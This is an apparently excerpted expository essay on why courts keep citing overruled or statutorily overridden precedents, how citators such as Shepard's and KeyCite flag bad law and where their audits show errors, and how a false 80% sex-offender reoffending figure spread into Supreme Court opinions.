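Some events reject an old decision more thoroughly than others. One statute may reject everything the decision said, while another changes a single point and leaves the rest as good law. Broughman and Widiss scored each event for depth, meaning how completely it rejected the old decision, and for explicitness, meaning how openly the Court or Congress disapproved of it. Deeper and more explicit events led to larger drops in citations after both overrulings and overrides. But at every level of depth and of explicitness, citations fell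 further after an overruling than after an override, so greater thoroughness alone does not explain the difference.

The researchers also looked at which part of a decision later opinions cited. Legal publishers summarize each point of law in an opinion in a short headnote, and Shepard's tracks citations to each headnote. For a random subset of the decisions, the researchers marked by hand which headnotes the overruling or override had superseded. Citations to the superseded points fell in both groups, but again much more after an overruling. So courts' continued citation of the still-valid parts of overridden decisions doesn't fully explain the gap.

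Matching can reduce two weaknesses in the design but not remove them. The Supreme Court often criticizes a precedent for years before overruling it, so lower courts may already have been citing it less during the five baseline years. The drop measured after the overruling would then understate how much reliance the precedent lost in total. Congress may also tend to amend statutes in fields where litigation is growing. If citations to the affected precedents would have risen without the amendment, the study understates how much overrides reduce citations. The first problem would make the true gap between overrulings and overrides larger than the measured gap, but the second could explain part of the measured gap.

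### Ignorance or resistance

Judges who keep citing an overridden precedent may disagree with Congress, or they may not know that Congress has acted. Broughman and Widiss could partly separate these explanations by comparing types of override. In a restorative override, Congress repudiates the Court's reading as wrong. Other overrides update or clarify a statute, sometimes at the Court's invitation. Citations fell faster after restorative overrides than after updates and clarifications, the opposite of what one would expect if judges were resisting Congress. The researchers also found no sign that judges' ideology was driving the citations.

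Missing information fits this pattern better. A restorative override tends to attract press coverage, whereas an update may be a few lines in a major reform of tax or bankruptcy law. Citators mostly flag an overridden decision only after a judge has noticed the new statute, and on average they take more than four years to do so. Lawyers who rely on these flags will therefore keep citing the old case in their briefs, and a busy judge may take the citation from a brief.

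The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody asked the judges what they knew. Broughman and Widiss mention another possible cause, which is that the reach of an override can be unclear. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that discrimination because of pregnancy was not sex discrimination, and Congress overrode that decision two years later. Courts have since disagreed about related issues such as breastfeeding and access to contraception. Some have concluded that Congress adopted the dissenting justices' reasoning, while others have treated the majority's reasoning as still controlling wherever the new law's text doesn't apply.

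When Congress overrides a precedent on one statute, it can be just as unclear whether the override affects other statutes with similar wording. In 1991 Congress changed what plaintiffs must prove about an employer's motive under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination. It did not amend the other discrimination statutes, although a House committee report said that courts should interpret them consistently with the change. Some lower courts applied the new standard to those statutes, and others kept following the old precedent. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected both approaches for age discrimination by private employers and announced a different standard. The Court treated Congress's failure to amend the age statute as a deliberate choice. Widiss considers this an unrealistic view of how Congress works.

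A citation count cannot prove that any particular court made a mistake, because the case may concern events before the amendment, or the opinion may use a part of the precedent that survived. Widiss concedes this and relies on the overall pattern, arguing that if overrides worked as intended, citations should drop sizably, as they do after overrulings. That is a good argument that something is going wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate, and someone would have to read the opinions to find out what the errors look like.

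### Disability cases after the 2008 amendments

Widiss uses the term "shadow precedent" for an overridden precedent that courts continue to follow, and looked for examples in disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people who have an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, and people whom an employer regards as having one. The Supreme Court read this definition strictly in *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999) and *Toyota v. Williams* (2002). In *Sutton*, for example, it held that courts should take account of treatments or devices that correct an impairment when judging how limiting it is.

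In 2008 Congress passed amendments that named both decisions, rejected their reasoning and required courts to interpret "disability" broadly. Overrides are rarely this clear. The bill had strong bipartisan support and was widely covered in the general and legal press.

Widiss (2015), in *Still Kickin' After All These Years*, examined how courts applied the new law in opinions from 2013 to 2015. She checked that the events in each case happened after the amendments took effect on January 1, 2009, so the old definition could not apply. Many courts applied the change correctly, and total citations to the two precedents had dropped sharply. But numerous opinions still followed the precedents on points the amendments had unquestionably displaced.

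In some of these opinions, the court never mentioned the amendments. In others, it acknowledged that Congress had superseded part of the old case law but wrongly claimed that the part it relied on was still good law. In others still, the court recognized that Congress had superseded the Supreme Court's decisions but followed a decision of its own circuit that rested on them.

This last mistake is easy to make. Suppose a federal appeals court adopted the *Sutton* test in 2003, and a trial judge in the same circuit is deciding a disability case in 2013. The judge looks for binding authority and finds the 2003 decision, which is closer to the facts than *Sutton* and comes from the court that will hear any appeal. The 2008 amendments name *Sutton* but not the circuit decision, and the circuit has never overruled it. The decision looks like good law unless the judge asks what it was based on.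 The Supreme Court deliberately preserved the holdings that depended on *Chevron* in *Loper Bright*, but Congress did not choose to preserve the circuit decisions built on *Sutton*, which survived because nobody had gone back to check them.

Mistakes were especially common when plaintiffs said that an employer had regarded them as disabled. Under the old precedents, they had to show that the employer believed their impairment substantially limited a major life activity. The amendments dropped this requirement, so plaintiffs now generally need to show only that the employer acted because of an actual or perceived impairment, unless the impairment is both minor and short-lived. A court that applies the old test may dismiss a claim that the statute allows.

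In many of the cases Widiss found, the outcome might have been the same under the correct law because the plaintiff's claim failed for an independent reason. But other courts cited several of these opinions and repeated the error. A researcher who finds the old test in a 2014 opinion could easily conclude that it had survived the 2008 amendments. Simply preferring newer opinions therefore won't fix the problem in legal databases or in language models trained on legal texts, because a recent opinion can repeat an old error.

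Widiss assumes that many of these errors began with lawyers who briefed the wrong standard. Judges still have their own duty to apply the governing statute, particularly when a plaintiff has no lawyer. Widiss also argues that mistakes probably make up a large share of all citations to overridden precedents, because most overrides are less clear and less famous than this one. The argument is plausible, but it extrapolates from one statute. The study shows that the errors exist and how they spread, but it doesn't estimate how often courts make them.

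Most of the proposed remedies concern where research begins. Lawyers and judges should start with the current statute and check whether each precedent predates the current wording. Judges who notice an override should say so in their opinions, which prompts the citators to flag the old case. Widiss (2009), in *Shadow Precedents and the Separation of Powers*, proposed that an overridden interpretation should no longer bind lower courts. Courts would presume that the override had displaced the old reading and would interpret the statute afresh, unless someone could show that Congress had meant to keep it. A small amendment could then reopen questions considered settled. But even a mistaken reopening makes a court read the statute, whereas under the present default nobody may notice the problem.

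### Courts that change slowly or only in part

Net citations measure how much courts use an old case in total. In a 2002 study, the political scientists Sara Benesh and Malia Reddick instead measured how quickly each federal court of appeals complied after the Supreme Court overruled a precedent. The two measures can give different results, because a circuit may adopt the new rule in the first case that raises it while other judges in the same circuit go on citing the old case for years.

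A court can also cite the right case and still not apply it fully. The legal scholar Matthew Tokson argued in 2015 that judges sometimes adopt new rules incompletely because they are used to the old rule and the new one may take more work to apply. The disability cases fit this explanation only partly. Congress wanted courts to spend less time deciding whether someone has a disability, so the new test is easier. But a judge who finds that the plaintiff is covered must then deal with the rest of the case, which the old test often let judges avoid. A study that only counts citations would miss this resistance, because the opinion would cite the amended statute.

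### Precedents that the Supreme Court undermines without overruling

Each precedent discussed so far lost its force on a specific date. The Supreme Court often weakens a precedent gradually, which makes it much harder to say what lower courts should do. In *Disfavored Supreme Court Precedent in the Lower Federal Courts*, Bradley and Grove (2025) call a precedent disfavored if the Court has suggested giving it less weight than seemed right when the Court issued it. They sampled federal appeals decisions on three such precedents and recorded whether judges still applied them.

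#### The *Lemon* test

*Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971) set out a test for whether a government action unlawfully establishes religion. Courts had to ask whether the action had a secular purpose, whether its effect was to favor religion, and whether it entangled the government too much with religion. Critics attacked the test from the start, and the Supreme Court applied it only some of the time. It ignored *Lemon* in 1983 when it upheld prayers in a state legislature. It used a different test for a graduation prayer in 1992, then returned to *Lemon* a year later. Justice Scalia complained that the test kept rising "like some ghoul in a late-night horror movie". The majority answered in a footnote that there was a proper way to bury a precedent and that the Court had not overruled this one. On one day in 2005, the Court applied *Lemon* to strike down one display of the Ten Commandments, and four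 justices voted to uphold another without applying the test.

Bradley and Grove found 366 federal appeals decisions that discussed *Lemon* and coded every fifth one from 1971 to 2023, about 73 in all. Courts kept applying the test throughout that period, and judges appointed by presidents of both parties used it. The sample has fewer than two decisions a year, so it is better evidence that the test survived than of small changes in its use.

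Some judges began to treat *Lemon* differently after 2019, when the Supreme Court allowed a large cross to stay on public land. No majority opinion in that case rejected *Lemon*, but six justices, writing in separate opinions, rejected it for monuments of this kind. The Eleventh Circuit explicitly added up those votes and declared that *Lemon* no longer applied to religious displays. A Seventh Circuit judge objected to adding votes this way, pointing out that scholars had been predicting the end of *Lemon* for decades.

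In 2021 the Ninth Circuit ruled for a school district against Joseph Kennedy, a high school football coach who prayed on the field after games. It relied on a version of the *Lemon* test in which courts ask whether the government appears to endorse religion. The Supreme Court reversed in 2022, holding that the Ninth Circuit was wrong to use the test because the Court had "long ago abandoned" it. The record doesn't support that account. Appeals courts had applied *Lemon* steadily until then, the three dissenting justices thought the Court was overruling it for the first time, and when the Court described *Lemon* as abrogated in 2023, it cited the 2022 decision.

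This is hard to reconcile with *Agostini*, in which the Court approved of a trial court for following a precedent that the Court was about to overrule. The Ninth Circuit had done much the same thing, and the Supreme Court said it had erred. If the Court treats lower courts this way, they have a reason to start guessing which precedents it will overrule.

#### *Bivens* claims

*Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), a case about a search by drug agents, allowed people to seek damages from federal officials who violated their constitutional rights. In 1979 the Supreme Court extended the remedy to a congressional employee who alleged sex discrimination, and in 1980 to a prisoner denied medical care. It has refused every such claim since then but has declined to overrule *Bivens*.

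Bradley and Grove found 1,610 appeals decisions on *Bivens*. They coded every tenth decision through 2014 and every fifth from 2015 to 2023. Until the mid-1990s, courts of appeals heard fairly few of these cases and accepted a relatively large share of the claims, including some under constitutional provisions to which the Supreme Court had never extended *Bivens*. Over the next twenty years, the number of cases rose dramatically and the share of successful claims fell. Judges often avoided the main question by dismissing a suit on other grounds, for instance because the plaintiff had filed too late. After 2017, the numbers of cases and successful claims both dropped sharply.

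The change in 2017 came from *Ziglar v. Abbasi*. The Supreme Court had been rejecting *Bivens* claims since 1983, but in that case it also rewrote the test. A court must now ask whether a case differs in any meaningful way from the three that the Supreme Court accepted. If it does, almost any reason for caution is enough to reject the claim. The Third Circuit had twice allowed a claim by Charles Mack, a prisoner, that prison officials had retaliated against him for complaining about mistreatment, the second time in 2016. It rejected the claim in 2020 because of *Ziglar*.

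Courts applying the new test from *Ziglar* did not always agree. In 2021 the Fifth Circuit rejected a suit by a man who said that a federal agent had threatened to shoot him, partly because this happened in a parking lot and the original search took place in a home. In 2023 the Seventh Circuit dismissed that kind of distinction as trivial and let a man sue a drug agent who had allegedly punched him in a hotel lobby.

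The results for *Chevron* were closer to those for *Lemon*. Bradley and Grove coded every fifth of 288 appeals decisions from 2013 to 2023. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, yet appeals courts continued to do so at a fairly steady rate until about 2021. The rate then seems to have dropped partly because the government's lawyers were relying on *Chevron* less often. This is a general problem with samples of published decisions, which depend on the arguments parties choose to make as well as on how courts rule. *Bivens* successes, for example, fell after 2017 partly because fewer people brought *Bivens* claims.

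The three histories suggest that judges follow a stated test as long as it stands, even if the Supreme Court has stopped using it. Replacing the test changed their behavior much faster than decades of criticism or silence did. Three precedents are a small basis for a general rule, and Bradley and Grove picked them because they were prominent. But the pattern fits the difference between overrulings and overrides: courts respond quickly when another court states the change in an opinion, and poorly when they have to infer it.

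#### Which signals lower courts should follow

Scholars have usually offered lower courts two models. Under the prediction model, a judge decides a case as the current Supreme Court probably would. Under the authority model, the judge follows the rule in *Agostini* and does not try to predict what the Court would do. Bradley and Grove favor a version of the second model, which they call decisional authority. They argue that lower courts should read a precedent together with later majority opinions that narrow or criticize it, but should ignore weaker hints.

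| Signal from the Supreme Court | Example | Should lower courts act on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of the precedent | Justices attacking *Lemon* | Only if it appears in a majority opinion |
| Narrow application | *Ziglar* | Yes |
| Silence | Years without relying on *Chevron* | No |
| Conflicting decisions in a related field | Rulings on when a state's courts can hear a suit against an outside company | No |
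| A change in interpretive method | Growing reluctance to read a right to sue into statutes | No |

Bradley and Grove's main reason is that lower courts can be wrong when they predict that the Supreme Court will overrule a precedent. A long line of decisions on lawsuits against companies from other states seemed to show that the Court would reject an old rule under which a state could make such companies consent to being sued there, but the Court kept the rule in 2023. The Court also could not catch many mistaken predictions, since it decides about 60 cases a year and the lower federal courts decide more than 400,000. Bradley and Grove also argue that only the Court as an institution can change the law. If lower courts gave weight to separate opinions, one justice or a small group could weaken a precedent without winning a majority.

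A 1942 case shows the drawback of this position most clearly. In 1940, the Supreme Court had allowed public schools to make children salute the flag. Two years later, a trial court in West Virginia refused to follow that precedent, noting that four of the seven justices who remained from the earlier case had since called it unsound. The Supreme Court overruled the precedent in 1943. Under the decisional authority model, the trial court acted improperly, even though it correctly predicted the overruling and the children would otherwise have had to salute or face punishment. Bradley and Grove accept this result. They would let judges criticize a precedent while applying it, which helps the Supreme Court but does little for the losing party in the meantime.

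In practice, judges can disagree as much about how far a precedent has been narrowed as about whether the Supreme Court will overrule it. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) upheld limits on the president's power to fire members of certain federal agencies, and later decisions read it narrowly. In March 2025, a panel of the D.C. Circuit let President Trump remove members of two federal boards while their lawsuits continued. A dissenting judge accused the panel of forecasting what the Supreme Court would do, and the full court reversed the panel ten days later. One of the panel's judges replied that nobody had tried to overrule *Humphrey's Executor* and that the judges disagreed only about how much of it was left. Each side could cite binding decisions, as the model requires. The Supreme Court then let the removals take effect for the time being.

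Bradley and Grove think that whether the Court should overrule a precedent it no longer supports depends on the circumstances. The justices can learn how a doctrine works in practice from disagreement among lower courts, and the varied *Bivens* decisions before 2017 probably helped the Court write the new test. But a weakened precedent encourages people to bring cases they are almost certain to lose. The Court accepted this point in *Edwards v. Vannoy* (2021), which concerned an exception that would have let prisoners benefit from important new rules of criminal procedure after their appeals had ended. The Court had announced the exception in 1989 but had never found a rule that qualified. In *Edwards* it abolished the exception, explaining that keeping it offered defendants "false hope".

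## How accurate and how prompt citator warnings are

Courts use a precedent much less after it is overruled but only slightly less after a statute overrides it. One likely reason is that citators treat the two events very differently. The few independent audits suggest that the main services catch most overrulings that a court states outright. The services disagree widely about milder criticism, and they can take years to reflect a new statute.

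### From Greenleaf's list to the online services

In the early nineteenth century Simon Greenleaf, the only lawyer in Gray, Maine, relied in court on an English decision that seemed to settle his case. The court told him that the decision had been overruled and had no authority. Ogden (1993), in *Mastering the Lawless Science of Our Law*, recounts that Greenleaf then set out to find which other reported cases had lost their authority. He had little to work with, since by 1810 publishers had produced only 18 volumes of American case reports, and American lawyers cited English reports more often than their own.

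Joseph Story, the Supreme Court justice who heard cases in that region, sent Greenleaf a list of overruled cases from his own reading. Greenleaf published *A Collection of Cases Overruled, Doubted, or Limited in Their Application* in 1821, with blank pages bound in so owners could add to it. The first edition listed about 600 cases, and the third, in 1840, had 3,000.

Story warned Greenleaf that courts often discuss an old case at length and hint at doubts without clearly rejecting it. Greenleaf sometimes just reported what the judge had said. One entry notes that a chief justice had called the decision "a very strange case" and leaves the reader to decide how that affects its authority. Story preferred a code, and in 1818 he had suggested that a digest of Supreme Court cases include a table marking old decisions with letters, such as D for doubted and O for overruled. The digest came out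 without the table, but later citators used the same design.

A printed list goes out of date as soon as courts decide more cases. Klemp-Skirvin, in *Shepardizing citation research*, credits Frank Shepard, a lawbook salesman, with solving this by selling updates on subscription. In the 1870s Shepard began printing stamp-sized notes on gummed paper, which Illinois lawyers stuck in the margins of their case reports. The old page then carried a warning, unlike the printed page of *Jackson*. Lexis introduced its online version of Shepard's in 1999, two years after KeyCite appeared on Westlaw. The two have long dominated the market, although LawNext's *New Citators from vLex and Paxton* (2024) reported new competitors, including one from the AI startup Paxton AI.

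### How a later opinion becomes a colored flag

Kirschenfeld (2016), in *Yellow Flag Fever*, gives enough examples to follow the process from start to finish. In *Clemons v. Runck* (1975), a federal trial court in Ohio considered when a losing party must pay the winner's legal fees. The court listed five appeals court decisions, including *Brandenburger v. Thompson*, that had allowed such awards to people whose lawsuits enforced important public policies. It then noted that the Supreme Court had since disapproved of the practice.

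The citator first has to record that *Clemons* cites *Brandenburger*, which is fairly mechanical. Other fields have copied this step. Eugene Garfield, who launched the Science Citation Index in 1964, drew on Shepard's after a former vice president of the company wrote to him about it. But Kirschenfeld points out that medical indexes do not record whether a later article rejects an earlier one.

Next, an editor or a program reads the passage and picks a label for it. Shepard's uses a fixed list of labels with published definitions, and each label belongs to a symbol:

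| Shepard's label | What the later opinion does | Symbol as of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished by | Finds that the facts differ or that the law applies differently | Yellow triangle |
| Criticized by | Disagrees with the reasoning or result, perhaps without power to change its authority | Yellow triangle |
| Questioned by | Doubts that the case is still valid because of a later event, such as an overruling | Orange box with a Q |
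| Overruled in part by | Expressly nullifies part of the decision | Red hexagon |

KeyCite's labels stay closer to the wording of the opinions, and Westlaw did not define them. KeyCite had only two warning symbols, a red flag and a yellow flag. LexisNexis explains that Shepard's also puts a green symbol on cases that later courts have followed or affirmed, which KeyCite leaves unflagged.

An old case may collect dozens of labels, but a researcher sees one symbol at the top, normally the most serious. On Westlaw, a case gets a red flag only if a court at the same level or higher indicates that its authority has changed. *Brandenburger* may have had only a yellow flag because it came from an appeals court and *Clemons* came from a trial court.

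The two services also chose different labels. Kirschenfeld judged Shepard's "questioned by" correct. He thought KeyCite's "disagreed with by" was wrong because the Ohio court had reported that the Supreme Court rejected the rule, without giving its own opinion of *Brandenburger*. The distinction matters to a lawyer because an appeals decision remains in force if a trial judge disagrees with it, but not if the Supreme Court does.

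It is unclear how much of this work people do. Kirschenfeld mentions an earlier researcher who assumed that human editors applied the labels in Shepard's and software applied those in KeyCite, but nobody had verified this. The publisher Fastcase was more open about its citator, Bad Law Bot. In 2013 it worked by searching opinions for stock phrases such as "overruled on other grounds", taken from the *Bluebook*, the standard American citation guide. This kind of search can find an overruling only if a later court has described it in the expected words.

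### Hellyer's comparison of three services

In 2018 Paul Hellyer published what he believes is the largest statistical comparison of how well citators identify bad law. It covered Shepard's, KeyCite and Bloomberg Law's BCite. Hellyer collected 357 citing relationships (an older case paired with a later opinion that cites it) that at least one of the services had labeled as negative.

Kristina Niedringhaus reviewed the study for Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship. All three services labeled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships, or 15%. They agreed on the kind of negative treatment in about 11%.

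Hellyer also read the opinions to decide how each had treated the older case, because when services disagree, the one that left out a label may be right. By this measure, Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabeled about a third of the negative relationships, and BCite missed or mislabeled more than two thirds.

The omissions are probably less harmful than one might expect from the figures, because they involved unpublished opinions, which usually don't bind later courts. Mislabeling is worse, because a researcher who sees "distinguished by" has little reason to suspect that the case was overruled. Hellyer concluded that all three services had more trouble interpreting later opinions than finding them.

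The sample included four cases that the U.S. Supreme Court had later overruled. Every service mislabeled at least one relationship involving these cases, and one service failed to show three of the four as overruled. Hellyer also traced how such a mistake can cause other opinions to be mislabeled. Four cases are too few to show how often this happens or to rank the services on serious errors. But Supreme Court overrulings should be the easiest for an editor to get right, so any failures there are worrying.

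Hellyer sent the results to all three companies before publication, and the article describes and answers some of their criticisms. The companies had also defended their products in print after William Taylor compared Shepard's and KeyCite in 2000. Kirschenfeld later invited LexisNexis and Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, to publish data that others could check. The companies' marketing has been much more confident than any of the audits. Westlaw, for example, promoted KeyCite as the industry's most complete and accurate citator.

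These errors also affect the research on how long courts cite retired precedents. Broughman and Widiss calculated net citations from the labels in Shepard's. If an opinion rejects an old precedent and Shepard's records it as a neutral citation, the total goes up by one when it should go down by one. Equal error rates for overrulings and overrides would mostly add noise. But if Shepard's more often fails to label opinions that mention an override, part of the measured gap between overrulings and overrides comes from the citator's errors. The gap is probably too large for this to explain all of it, though nobody seems to have checked.

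### Warnings that every service missed

A relationship entered Hellyer's sample only if at least one service had labeled it negative, so the sample cannot reveal anything that all three missed. This makes the error rates too low. Let *n* be the number of negative relationships in the sample, *m* the number that one service missed or mislabeled, and *u* the number of others that every service missed. The service's true error rate is then

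(m + u) / (n + u),

which is higher than m/n whenever *u* is above zero. Suppose a sample contains 300 negative relationships and a service gets 100 of them wrong. Its error rate looks like 33%. If all the services missed another 60, the real rate is 160 out of 360, or 44%.

*u* can't be measured from the sample. Estimating it from the overlap between services would work only if their mistakes were independent, and they probably aren't, because an opinion that undermines an old case without naming it is hard for every service to catch. To measure *u*, a researcher would have to read a random selection of new opinions, record every negative treatment, and only then check the citators.

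Kirschenfeld's starting data provide a partial check of this kind, because Fastcase built its list without using KeyCite. Bad Law Bot identified 44,624 cases as negative, and Fastcase staff looked up 3,800 of them on Westlaw. KeyCite had a red flag on 3,465 (91%), a yellow flag on 227 (6%) and no flag on 108 (3%). So when a later court used one of the stock phrases, KeyCite nearly always gave some warning.

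This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but it applies to the easiest cases. The list also includes decisions that a higher court reversed on appeal, which are easier to track than criticism in an unrelated lawsuit. Some of the 108 unflagged cases may have been mistakes by Bad Law Bot, and Kirschenfeld doesn't explain how the staff chose the 3,800.

### Whether the labels are right, and what a yellow flag means

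Kirschenfeld's own study covered the 227 yellow flags. He excluded cases with negative history in their own litigation, such as an appeal, which left 116 cases flagged only because of unrelated lawsuits. For each one, he compared the most negative entry in KeyCite with the most negative entry in Shepard's. The two entries referred to the same later opinion in only 31 of the 116 cases.

Both services labeled 12 of these 31 cases "distinguished by" and used almost identical wording for two more. Kirschenfeld read the opinions in the other 17 and judged whether each service's label was accurate. Shepard's was right in 11 and KeyCite in nine. Both were right in five, and neither was right in two.

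The accuracy rate of about half comes from 17 cases on which the services had used different words, so it doesn't show how accurate citator labels are in general. These cases also came from an unusual group, which Bad Law Bot had marked as bad law and KeyCite had given only a mild warning. If the 14 matching labels were all correct, Shepard's was right in 25 of the 31 cases and KeyCite in 23. Kirschenfeld found 14 of Shepard's labels accurate in a separate sample of 19 cases. He made all these judgments alone and had to write his own definitions for KeyCite's labels, and he accepts that the results are not conclusive.

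A label can also be accurate but omit the most important fact. KeyCite gave *Mulhall v. Advance Security*, a 1994 federal appeals decision, a yellow flag because a later court had declined to follow it. Shepard's gave it a yellow triangle because that court had criticized it. Kirschenfeld rated both labels correct. But Bad Law Bot had found an opinion noting that the appeals court overruled *Mulhall* on another point in footnote 52 of a 2003 case. Neither KeyCite nor Shepard's listed the overruling as its most negative entry.

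Citators also attach mild warnings to too many different things. In the 116 cases, KeyCite's yellow flag covered 18 labels. Two of these, "declined to follow by" and "distinguished by", accounted for 51 cases. A precedent keeps all its authority when a court merely distinguishes it, but the same flag appeared on *Brandenburger*, whose rule the Supreme Court had rejected. The yellow triangle in Shepard's was more consistent, with two labels accounting for 35 of the 37 cases that had it.

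Lawyers have to read a case before citing it anyway, so Kirschenfeld asks what a vague warning adds. One answer is that a lawyer with forty search results can't read every later opinion about all of them, and the flags help her decide where to look first. That only works if the flags distinguish serious problems from trivial ones. Lawyers seem likely to start ignoring yellow flags if many of them mean very little, but Kirschenfeld knew of no observational study of lawyers using citators, and he didn't estimate how many yellow flags are unnecessary.

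### Why citators wait for a court to notice a statute

The audits by Hellyer and Kirschenfeld both started from later opinions, but when Congress overrides a precedent, there may be no later opinion for years. *Communication Breakdown* explains that Westlaw and Lexis rely almost entirely on what judges write, an approach that comes from the common law, where only a later decision can change the authority of an earlier one. Their editors generally wait for a court to compare a new statute with old cases.

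One reasonable argument for waiting to flag a decision as overridden is that an editor who relies on the statute alone may get it wrong. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, discuss *Brecht v. Abrahamson*, a 1993 decision about when a trial error is serious enough to undo a conviction. Congress appeared to replace the *Brecht* standard when it rewrote the law on prisoners' petitions in 1996, but the Supreme Court held in 2007 that the standard had survived. An editor who flagged *Brecht* as overridden in 1996 would have misled lawyers for eleven years.

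But waiting leaves the work to judges, who cannot easily notice most overrides. Restorative overrides come on average about three and a half years after the decision, while others take about 13 years and are often part of a large reform. The oldest decision in their study, *Strawbridge v. Curtiss* (1806), concerned which lawsuits between citizens of different states can go to federal court. Congress partly overrode it in 2005, in a statute about class actions.

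Deborah Widiss measured the resulting delay in a 2014 analysis. She checked when Westlaw first flagged each decision on Christiansen and Eskridge's list, which contains 286 overrides of 275 Supreme Court decisions. *Communication Breakdown* gives the average delay as more than four years. An earlier summary of the same research, *Practical Tips for Interpreting Statutory Overrides* (Widiss, 2015), gives it as almost four.

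The delay varied greatly by type of override. For restorative overrides, which made up only about a fifth of the total, the median delay was about four months, while decisions affected by other overrides typically went several years without a flag. The delay was also shorter for overrides enacted after 1987 than for older ones, and Widiss thinks better electronic research may have shortened it further. So four years describes the historical record well but may be too long for a statute passed today.

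The figure may also be too low. Christiansen and Eskridge looked for overrides by reading congressional committee reports and by following up every Supreme Court decision from 1964 to 2010 that Westlaw listed as superseded or called into doubt by a statute. The second method produced a large majority of the overrides they found after 1990. Neither method could find an override that no court had noticed and no committee report mentioned, so the longest delays are the most likely to be missing. Hellyer's sample similarly leaves out whatever every citator overlooked.

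Many overrides seem hard to find in advance. Richard Hasen, working mainly from committee reports, counted 46 since 1991, whereas Christiansen and Eskridge counted 120. Hasen found 73% of the restorative overrides on their list but only 18% of the rest. Congress may often not consider which precedents a large reform displaces.

About half of Westlaw's leads were not overrides. This isn't an error rate for KeyCite, because Christiansen and Eskridge defined overrides narrowly. For example, they left out statutes that displaced judge-made common law, even though a lawyer would want a warning about those.

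### Why so few overridden decisions get a red flag

Only about 20% of the overridden Supreme Court decisions had a red flag on Westlaw, and Widiss found the same share when she checked again in 2019. The low share is mostly due to Westlaw's rule about the rank of courts. No court ranks above the Supreme Court, so an overridden decision normally gets a red flag only after the Supreme Court itself states that Congress has displaced it. Even if every federal appeals court recognizes the override, the decision gets only a yellow flag, the same as if a trial judge had distinguished it.

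As an exception, Westlaw's rules call for an immediate red flag when a statute rejects a decision by name, but Widiss found that Westlaw didn't always follow this rule.

Many overrides change only part of a decision, so the 80% without a red flag should not necessarily all have one. In 1991 Congress overrode parts of *Wards Cove*, a decision about employment practices that disadvantage one racial group, but the Supreme Court followed *Wards Cove* in 2005 when it interpreted similar wording in the age discrimination statute. A red flag might lead lawyers to drop a precedent that still controls their case. But a yellow flag doesn't show whether Congress has rejected all of a decision, part of it or none.

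Some of this would be easy to fix. Christiansen and Eskridge printed their full list of overrides and the decisions they affected, and a publisher could use it to add a separate symbol for legislative change. *Communication Breakdown* suggests that the Congressional Research Service or another office could keep such a list up to date. Congress could also name in each statute the decisions it means to displace, although a major reform may affect too many for this to be practical.

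### Warnings about cases that relied on a retired one

An ordinary flag applies to the case that a later court discussed, but not to other decisions that relied on that case. A flag on *Sutton*, for example, doesn't extend to a 2003 appeals decision that adopted its test for disability. Both large services now warn about such decisions. KeyCite Overruling Risk, which Westlaw introduced in 2018, marks a decision that may no longer be good law because it relied on an overruled or otherwise invalid one, even if no court has questioned the decision itself. Shepard's At Risk has a similar purpose.

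This is the closest that commercial citators come to a truth maintenance system. A truth maintenance system records the reasons for each conclusion, but a citator has to infer them from the text of an opinion, where a court may cite an old case as its main authority, as background, or for a point that nobody has overruled.

No independent researcher appears to have published a test of either product. Even a fairly accurate system could produce many false alarms, because most decisions that cite a precedent don't depend on it. Suppose 2,000 decisions cite an overruled case and 100 of them depend on it. A system that correctly marks 90 of those 100 and wrongly marks 5% of the other 1,900 will issue 185 warnings, and 95 of them will be wrong.

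Two problems would remain even if the system identified reliance perfectly. First, when a statute overrides a precedent, the decisions that rely on it get no warning until someone flags the precedent, so any delay in noticing the statute also delays those warnings. Second, some dependent decisions remain valid in part. For example, the decisions that *Loper Bright* preserved keep their holdings but not their method, and a single symbol can't show both.

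A fair audit would start with a random sample of decisions that cite a retired precedent and have lawyers judge which holdings still stand before they see any flags. The sample would need to include decisions like those that survived the overruling of *Chevron*, because otherwise a system that flagged every citing case would appear very accurate.

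## False facts and invented cases in judicial opinions

Citators help much less with false authority than with retired precedents. False authority includes a false statistic in a valid opinion or a citation to a case that never existed. The best-documented false statistic had been in Supreme Court opinions for 13 years when two researchers published its origin. Lawyers have caught some invented cases in judges' orders much faster, but the courts' corrections were sometimes incomplete.

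### The "frightening and high" reoffending rate

In *McKune v. Lile* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a Kansas prison program that required sex offenders to admit their past crimes as part of their treatment. In the lead opinion, Justice Kennedy defended the program partly by putting the reoffending rate of untreated offenders as high as 80%, a risk he called "frightening and high". A year later, in *Smith v. Doe*, the Court upheld Alaska's sex offender registry, even for people convicted before the registry existed. Kennedy wrote that opinion too, and repeated the phrase.

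*Frightening and High* (Ellman and Ellman, 2015) traced the figure back through its citations. *McKune* cited only a 1988 Justice Department manual on treating imprisoned sex offenders, which the Court probably found in a federal government brief supporting Kansas. The manual cited only an article in *Psychology Today*, a magazine for general readers. The article was written by a counselor about the treatment program the counselor ran in an Oregon prison, and it gave no source for the figure.

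| Year | Where the claim appeared | What it was | Support given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | *Psychology Today* | As many as 80% of untreated offenders released from prison reoffend | None |
| 1988 | Justice Department manual | The same estimate | The magazine article |
| 2002 | *McKune v. Lile* | Untreated offenders reoffend at a rate as high as 80%, a "frightening and high" risk | The manual |
| 2003 | *Smith v. Doe* | The risk that sex offenders will reoffend is "frightening and high" | *McKune* |
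| 2017 | North Carolina's argument in the Supreme Court | The Court has recognized that sex offenders have a high rate of reoffending | The Court's own opinions |

The claim became broader with repetition. The magazine gave an upper figure for untreated offenders, but the phrase in *Smith* covered sex offenders generally and included no number that anyone could check. By 2017, a lawyer defending a state ban on social media use could cite the Supreme Court as the source.

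Official figures that cast doubt on the claim appeared within months of *Smith*. In November 2003 the Justice Department's statistics bureau reported that 5.3% of 9,691 male sex offenders released from prison in 1994 were arrested for another sex crime within three years. The true rate is higher, because arrests miss unreported crimes, and nobody knows it exactly, but there was never any evidence for the 80% figure.

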